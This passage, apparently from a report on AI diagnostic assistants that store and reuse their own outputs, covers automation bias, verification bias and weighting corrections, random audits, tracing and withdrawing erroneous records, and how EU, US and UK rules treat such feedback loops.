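That contrast may be exaggerated. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, many were judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician who then changed nothing would seem to have followed harmful advice. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The researchers found no patients harmed as a result.

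### Automation bias at sign-off

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. It matters here because the person who signs off a stored diagnosis usually sees that diagnosis first.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI and its errors. Each worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The gap was presumably larger on the cases with planted errors, since the suggestions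 for the other three were sound.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment that found a much bigger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

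Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias led pathologists to make errors in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether or not the suggestions were right. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received AI-written material from notes by those who hadn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what doctors do when the material contains a wrong diagnosis.

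The pathology result suggests having reviewers enter their own diagnosis before they see the stored one, so that agreement is some evidence that the record is correct. Making rejection as easy as acceptance also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If reviewers could accept a record with one click but had to fill in a form to reject it, they would accept many records, and those acceptances would reveal little about whether the records were correct.

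Warnings can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half the physicians saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion, based on the average rating from three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the colour from that of the general accuracy figure, and a suggestion can get a green light wrongly if the three models misjudge it.

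### Verification bias

Even if every check is sound, the validated records can give a false picture because clinicians don't choose at random which patients to test. This distortion is called verification bias.

Suppose the case base holds outcomes for 1,000 patients with chest pain. The assistant flagged 100 of them as having an infarction, and the hospital tested 80 of those. It followed up only 45 of the 900 unflagged patients. The last two rows of the table add invented test results.

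| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored outcomes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Checked, so validated | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Share of all outcomes | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of validated outcomes | 64% | 36% | 100% |
| Infarctions found by checking | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Infarctions expected in the whole group | 75 | 40 | 115 |

Flagged patients make up 10% of the patients in the store but 64% of those validated. About half of the validated patients (62 of 125) had an infarction, compared with an expected 11.5% of all patients. A search that ranks validated records first would therefore repeatedly return infarction cases as precedents.

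Infarctions that the assistant missed are also hard to find in the same store. There should be about 40 among the unflagged patients, but only two are in the validated pool. The other 38 or so are still recorded under other diagnoses. In the validated records alone, the assistant caught 60 of 62 infarctions (97%), but the estimate for all patients is 75 of 115 (65%).

In the Nigerian trial, research staff offered tests for anaemia, urinary infection and malaria to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had ordered them. The physicians had ordered no test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to be anaemic, or for about four in five of those with signs of a urinary infection. A case base validated from routine test orders would have missed those cases.

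After AI feedback on whom to test, health workers wanted anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients instead of 9.1%, but the share of patients with undetected anaemia barely fell, from 10.0% to 9.8%.

#### Weighting by the chance of being checked

One correction is to count each validated record in inverse proportion to its chance of being checked:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{P(\text{checked})}$$

Flagged patients had an 80% chance of being included in the sample, so each counts as 1.25 patients. Unflagged patients had a 5% chance, so each counts as 20. With 60 infarctions among the flagged patients and 2 among the unflagged, the weighted total is $60 \times 1.25 + 2 \times 20 = 115$, which estimates the number in the whole store.

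The estimate is fragile because 40 of the 115 infarctions are extrapolated from two patients. With two infarctions in 45 patients, the 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 11 to 133. The weights are also better suited to estimating rates than to ranking cases. If the search multiplied an unflagged patient's influence by 20, one unusual case could dominate the prompt. It would be safer to leave the ranking unchanged and show the model the weighted infarction rate alongside the retrieved cases.

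Weighting fails for patient groups in which nobody is checked, because they have no checked records to weight up. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that the usual corrections assume everybody has some chance of being checked, which is often untrue when experts decide whom to check. Weighting also assumes that the stored data include whatever made the clinician order the test. If doctors test the patients who look grey and sweaty, and the record doesn't mention it, the weights will be wrong.

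Where experts almost always decide against a check, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' prediction in place of the missing outcome. This made no difference to overall accuracy on records from a child-abuse hotline, though it helped in a partly artificial version of the data. The method assumes that consistent experts are correct, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can also come from a shared misconception. The untested anaemia in Nigeria is a reason not to rely on this method in a clinical store.

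### Random audits

A random audit gives every unvalidated record a known chance of being checked. A program draws the sample, and reviewers apply the same check to each selected record, however convincing it looks.

In the chest-pain store, the hospital could check another 90 unflagged patients, chosen at random. That would raise each unflagged patient's chance of being checked from 5% to 15% and cut their weight from 20 to about 6.7. It would also reduce the flagged share of the validated pool from 64% to 37%.

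An audit also measures the error rate of the records that nobody has checked. If reviewers draw 200 unvalidated records and find 30 wrong, the estimate $\hat{p}$ is 15%. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, which gives about 11% to 21%. Auditing 800 records with the same share of errors would narrow this to about 13% to 18%. At 18 minutes each, 200 reviews take 60 hours and 800 take 240, so the extra precision is expensive. Once the hospital has split the errors by true diagnosis, they can replace the guessed error rates in the ranking weights.

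Rare conditions need separate, larger samples. If the 200 records include ten for patients with one such condition and all ten are correct, the true error rate for that condition could still be as high as 28%.

Patients who can't be traced also make the error rate less certain. Suppose reviewers reach only 160 of the 200 patients and find 24 errors. That is still 15%, but the error rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 12%, if all 40 missing records are right, to 32%, if all are wrong. Trying harder to trace those 40 may be more useful than sampling new patients.

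Asking the model to check itself many times is no substitute. In Zhang and Martinez (2025), *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven language models judged ten times over whether each of a set of answers was correct. If two judgements of the same item have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ of them are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the main set of questions, $\rho$ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More repetitions hardly help, because the limit is $1/\rho$.

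A model's judgements can still make an audit more precise. Zhang and Martinez discuss methods, such as prediction-powered inference, that correct these judgements using a random sample of trusted ones. Suppose a model marks 10% of all unvalidated records as wrong. It marks 9% of the 200 audited records as wrong, but 15% of them actually are. The corrected estimate for all unvalidated records is $10 + (15 - 9) = 16\%$. This works even if the model is inaccurate, provided the audited records are a random sample.

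### Where to spend physicians' time

Audits measure errors, but they are a slow way to find and fix them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, show a faster way. They re-examined MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which a model reads a patient's notes and computes a medical risk score. GPT-4 had helped to produce its reference answers. The review of 1,047 answers had three stages:

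1. **Automated audit.** A language model checked each answer along with the working behind it. Five copies ran independently, and an answer counted as a likely error if at least four objected. They flagged 26.6%.
2. **Blind recomputation.** Another set of five copies saw only the notes and the question, and calculated the score afresh. They could reply that it was impossible to compute. Enough of them agreed on 887 of the answers, and 286 of these conflicted with the original.
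3. **Physician review.** Three physicians took 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician to each, and worked them out, mostly without seeing either earlier answer. They agreed with the recomputed answer in 74% of cases and with the original in 20%.

The 20% applies only to the worst disputes, not to the benchmark as a whole, but it does show how well the first two stages directed the physicians' effort. A hospital with 20 physician hours a month has time for about 66 reviews of 18 minutes each. If 15% of its records are wrong, 66 random reviews will find about ten errors, whereas 66 targeted reviews will find about 53 if 80% of the disputed records are wrong, as here. Targeting would probably work less well in a real case base, because the notes usually contain enough to work out a risk score but often not enough to work out a diagnosis.

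Physicians should still spend some of their time checking random records. The five copies were the same model, so an error they all shared would otherwise never reach a physician. The 160 answers on which the copies couldn't agree also need attention, because they are probably the hard ones.

In a case base, the easiest check comes first and needs no model. A simple program can compare stored diagnoses with later laboratory results and discharge codes, and set aside records that conflict. A second model can then diagnose each remaining patient from the full file without seeing the stored outcome. Physicians would review the records where its diagnosis differs from the stored outcome, plus a random sample of those where the two match. This selection reintroduces verification bias, because disputed records are more likely to be validated. Each record should therefore include its probability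 of selection so that the hospital can weight the results correctly.

### Withdrawing a record

Three hours after the man arrived, his troponin is still flat, and his doctors rule out infarction. By then the woman's record, and others based on hers, may contain the same mistake.

The hospital can trace them through the list of retrieved cases stored with each record. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a security tool for AI agents that keeps such a list. Each stored entry is linked to its "parents", the entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it, and each link has a weight from 0 to 1. The weight can be 1 for everything in the prompt, or a score from a second language model that judges how much the parent influenced the new text. If the internals of the agent's model are accessible, the weight can also be based on that model's attention to each entry.

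Distrust then passes from parent to child, much as in Veracium's weakest-source rule, except that only strong links count. Levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an outside source), and the level of a new entry $c$ is

$$\text{level}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \text{level}(p)$$

The bracket is 1 if the weight of the link from parent $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. If the man's record rises to level 2 and its link to the woman's record is strong, her record also rises to at least level 2, as does any record strongly linked to hers.

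If the threshold is too high, an error can't be traced through all the records it affects. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link was 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fourth link then has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.30 the error can no longer be traced at the fifth record. Their tests concern deliberate tampering, so they don't show how well the weights would trace an honest misdiagnosis.

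Two of MemLineage's rules would need to change for a case base. MemLineage treats an entry with no strongly linked parent as trusted, but a diagnosis with no known influences should start as unvalidated. Distrust also persists down an unbroken chain of strong links, and a check on the woman's own outcome should break that chain.

With these links in place, a withdrawal could go as follows:

1. Mark the man's record as refuted and stop the search from returning it as a case of infarction. MemLineage never erases an entry. It adds a "tombstone", a signed note that names the entry and the reason for removing it, so an investigator can still see what the woman's prompt contained.
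2. Follow the links to every descendant, and hide the unvalidated ones from the search until somebody has looked at them.
3. Re-check each descendant against that patient's own tests and follow-up. Correct the ones that are wrong, and restore the ones that hold up.
4. Find any general rules or summaries that drew on these cases and rewrite them, because the assistant can otherwise recreate the error after the original is gone.
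5. Tell the clinicians of every patient whose care the record may have affected.

If each case enters the prompts of five later patients, three generations come to as many as $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ records, and re-checking them at 18 minutes each would take about 47 hours. Reviewers can use link weights to check the most likely errors first. The hospital can also run the assistant again for each patient with the man's case left out. Any record whose answer changes needs urgent attention, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the record is correct, because the other cases in the prompt may come from the same mistake.

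To find the patients affected by a withdrawn record, the hospital needs a log of every search as well as links between records. The log should include the patient, the time and the cases returned. A doctor may have read the assistant's answer and saved nothing, so there would be no later record linked to the withdrawn one, even though the advice may have changed the treatment. The hospital should start with patients who are still under treatment.

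The patient record has to be searched separately. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that safety has to be measured after a note is signed, because other people and programs then copy, summarise and code its contents. The man's refuted diagnosis of infarction could be in a discharge letter, a billing code and his family doctor's problem list, all of which are outside the case base.

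Records that the assistant saved before the hospital began logging prompts have no links to follow. For those, the best available approach is to pull every case the same version of the assistant wrote about similar patients after the man's entry appeared, and to check the ones that contain the word "infarction" first.

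## Legal duties on feedback loops and changing case bases

Regulators usually require an assessment of a medical product before it goes on sale, but a case base continues to grow with every patient after that. The European Union has a rule about feedback loops, though it may not cover stored cases. The United States lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance, and the United Kingdom has recently clarified which documentation tools are medical devices. None of the three has a rule on ranking validated records above unvalidated ones.

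### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. AI software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it, according to the International Bar Association's *AI-based medical devices*. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside this category, as RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes. Software that suggests a diagnosis of infarction would normally need outside assessment.

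Article 15(4) contains two relevant duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*:

- Every high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.
- Developers of systems that "continue to learn" after release must remove, or at least minimise, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

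The Act doesn't define "biased". If the assistant misreads the same ECG pattern every time, its stored diagnoses are biased in the statistical sense. A single random mistake, such as one wrong "myocardial infarction", is harder to call biased, even if later answers copy it.

### Does a growing case base "continue to learn"?

The assistant's language model has fixed parameters, and only its store changes. Whether that counts as learning is unsettled.

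Changing a system's case base is arguably not learning, because in machine learning the word ordinarily refers to training that adjusts a model's parameters. Article 3 of the Act likewise defines training data as data used for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". A wider meaning could also cover a hospital's record software, which gives a different answer after the laboratory files a new result, though few people would say that the software has learned anything.

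The argument in favour rests partly on the wording of the feedback rule, which refers to "input", not training data. Article 3 defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. The man's stored case fits that definition when the assistant retrieves it for the woman. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) likewise describes feedback loops as outputs shaping later data, a description that doesn't depend on retraining.

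The Act also covers high-risk systems that don't use model training, for which Article 10, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has a separate provision. If "learn" meant only fitting parameters, the feedback rule could never apply to these systems, including classic case-based reasoning systems, which learn by retaining cases.

The wider reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, since EHRAgent's accuracy fell when it reused its own answers, even though its model never changed. The objection about record software is also weaker if the rule covers only systems that store their own outputs. But that limit comes from the idea of feedback, not from the word "learn", so the text allows either reading. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and could settle the question in them.

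Developers might even prefer the wider reading. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as one if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A developer who argues that updating the case base isn't learning can't rely on that exception.

The choice matters less because other parts of Article 15 apply whether or not the assistant has "learned". A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and its instructions must declare its accuracy. In the simple model of the loop, wrong answers rose from 10% to 25% as the store filled with the assistant's own output. Instructions that still declared 90% accuracy would then be wrong. A provider therefore needs to test the system as the store grows, not only at launch.

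Article 10 is less helpful because its quality criteria apply to training, validation and testing data sets, and don't clearly cover cases that a finished model only uses as input.

These design duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that sells the system. A hospital that adds its own write-back feature to a purchased assistant might become the provider under Article 25 if the addition is a substantial modification. The original company would then have to tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes.

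### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14(4)(b), the people assigned to this task must be able to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. This applies in particular to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

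This duty requires a provider to make awareness possible, but not to measure how often clinicians accept wrong suggestions. The physicians in the Pakistani trial accepted some wrong suggestions despite 20 hours of training. A doctor who knows about automation bias still can't detect a false precedent if the screen shows the assistant's answer without the stored cases behind it.

### When the EU duties apply

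None of these high-risk duties applied as of December 2026. The European Union postponed them in July but didn't amend the text of Articles 14 or 15.

| System | When Articles 14 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Either kind, if already on the market before its date | Only after a significant change in design |
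| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

This is a one-year delay for devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. An emergency department's assistant might fit both of the first two rows if it also triages patients, so its provider would be safer planning for 2027.

The third row could matter a great deal for case bases. Suppose a company starts selling the chest-pain assistant in July 2028 with automatic storage built in, and the assistant's case base then grows from 5,000 records to 50,000. This growth arguably doesn't change the design, so the assistant could stay outside Article 15 for years. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, including one that a private hospital buys in 2029. If the company instead added automatic storage after August 2028,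 that would be much easier to classify as a significant change.

The duties could also shrink before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt further rules specifying where device law already gives equivalent protection, and those rules may limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to those devices. A separate proposal to revise device law would go further by moving medical devices to another part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

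### Which systems the FDA treats as devices

In the United States, the first issue is whether the software is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

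1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

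The chest-pain assistant would almost certainly be a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having an infarction. Such software is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The contents of the case base do not affect this classification.

The FDA interprets "other medical information" as peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and similar information that is "independently verified and validated as accurate, reliable, not omitting material information". A store of unchecked model diagnoses doesn't fit that description. A tool that supports slower decisions, such as choosing a long-term treatment, could therefore lose its exclusion from the definition of a medical device if it starts with published studies and later begins retrieving its own conclusions.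 This is an inference, because the FDA gives no example of a program that stores its own answers.

Software can use a database of past patients and still be excluded from the definition of a device. One excluded example compares a patient with chronic lung disease to similar people in a database and lists follow-up options. Exclusion also depends on what the software shows the clinician. A program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies is excluded if it provides the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments is a device because it does neither. By analogy, to be excluded, an assistant that relies on retrieved cases would have to show the clinician those cases and what supports their outcomes.

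Programs that summarise a patient's data, match a diagnosis to current guidelines or list treatment options can also fall outside device rules if they meet all four criteria. The FDA doesn't review these programs before sale, so nobody at the agency checks whether their stored output feeds back into later answers. The boundary is uncertain in places, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical".

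### Change plans for devices

If the assistant is a device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the manufacturer of an approved device then needs no supplemental application for a change consistent with the plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column below shows what each part might contain for the chest-pain store, using invented numbers.

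| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Add up to 500 chest-pain cases a month, each with an outcome that meets the written promotion rule |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | Before each release, test the new store on 1,000 confirmed patients who aren't in it, and keep the old store if accuracy falls by more than one percentage point |
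| Assessment of their impact | Estimate how often stored errors lead to new ones, with separate results for rare diagnoses |

Predetermined change control plans can cover both changes that software makes automatically, including "continuous learning", and changes that need human review, according to JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Devices*. But the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and a change outside the plan needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

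Monthly batches fit these conditions well because the manufacturer can test each batch before any clinician relies on it. Immediate storage is much harder to reconcile with them because the man's diagnosis reaches the woman's prompt within 20 minutes, before anyone could verify the record or its effect on the system.

It isn't clear whether a new case counts as a "change to a device." A manufacturer could argue that the FDA approved a product that stores cases, so each addition is normal use. The FDA could answer that the additions alter the product's performance. Neither the statute nor the agency's summary of its guidance mentions retrieved cases, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on the normal-use argument.

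### The UK line between transcription and diagnosis

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) addressed AI scribes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. It published the guidance on 29 July 2026, although some reports date it to August. The guidance covers Great Britain, while EU device law applies in Northern Ireland.

The test is the product's intended purpose. A scribe isn't a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to do administrative work such as:

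- transcribing or summarising a consultation
- organising what was said into structured data, such as a medication list
- suggesting clinical codes for conditions that somebody explicitly mentioned
- drafting a letter or discharge summary from existing information

A clinician reviews the output in all of these examples. A product that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a medical device. So is a plain summariser whose manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't change this if the product or its marketing implies a medical use. This partly answers The Next Web's concern that vendors have an incentive to describe their products as passive transcribers.

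A scribe that invents a diagnosis doesn't become a device by doing so. The MHRA states that unintended outputs don't in themselves create a new intended purpose, though it expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before they resort to warnings. An error like the London man's false diabetes could therefore enter a record through a product that device law doesn't cover. (Annie processes documents, not speech, so this guidance would apply to it only by analogy.)

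In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe saves its transcripts to the patient record without a clinician's review, then decides which tests are needed and orders them. The MHRA classifies this product as a device because it acts to diagnose or treat the patient. The MHRA doesn't give an example of a scribe that only saves unreviewed notes, so the status of that product is unclear.

The chest-pain assistant would be a medical device in Great Britain too. Software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis is normally in class IIa, which requires certification by an outside body. Manufacturers must reconsider a product's status whenever they change it. Adding a feature that retrieves similar patients and suggests their diagnoses would turn a simple scribe into a device, but the guidance doesn't cover the gradual growth of a case base.

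The Royal College of Physicians objected to leaving some scribes outside device law. It noted in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that suppliers had previously needed a class I device registration to join the NHS's list of scribes. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an investigation on 6 August, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

### No rule on ranking by validation status

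Article 15, the FDA's decision support guidance and the MHRA's scribe guidance do not require systems to rank validated records above unvalidated ones, or to store a validation status at all.

The nearest provisions apply only indirectly. Ranking records by validation status could be one of the "appropriate mitigation measures" under Article 15(4), if that duty covers case bases. In the United States, the FDA's "verified and validated" wording helps determine whether software is a device, but it doesn't govern how search results are ranked. HL7's label for AI involvement could help a manufacturer document its records, but it wouldn't show which outcomes someone had checked.

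A manufacturer that wants to use validation status must therefore write its own rule in its risk management file or change plan. Once the rule is in an approved change plan, the manufacturer must follow it for any change made under that plan.
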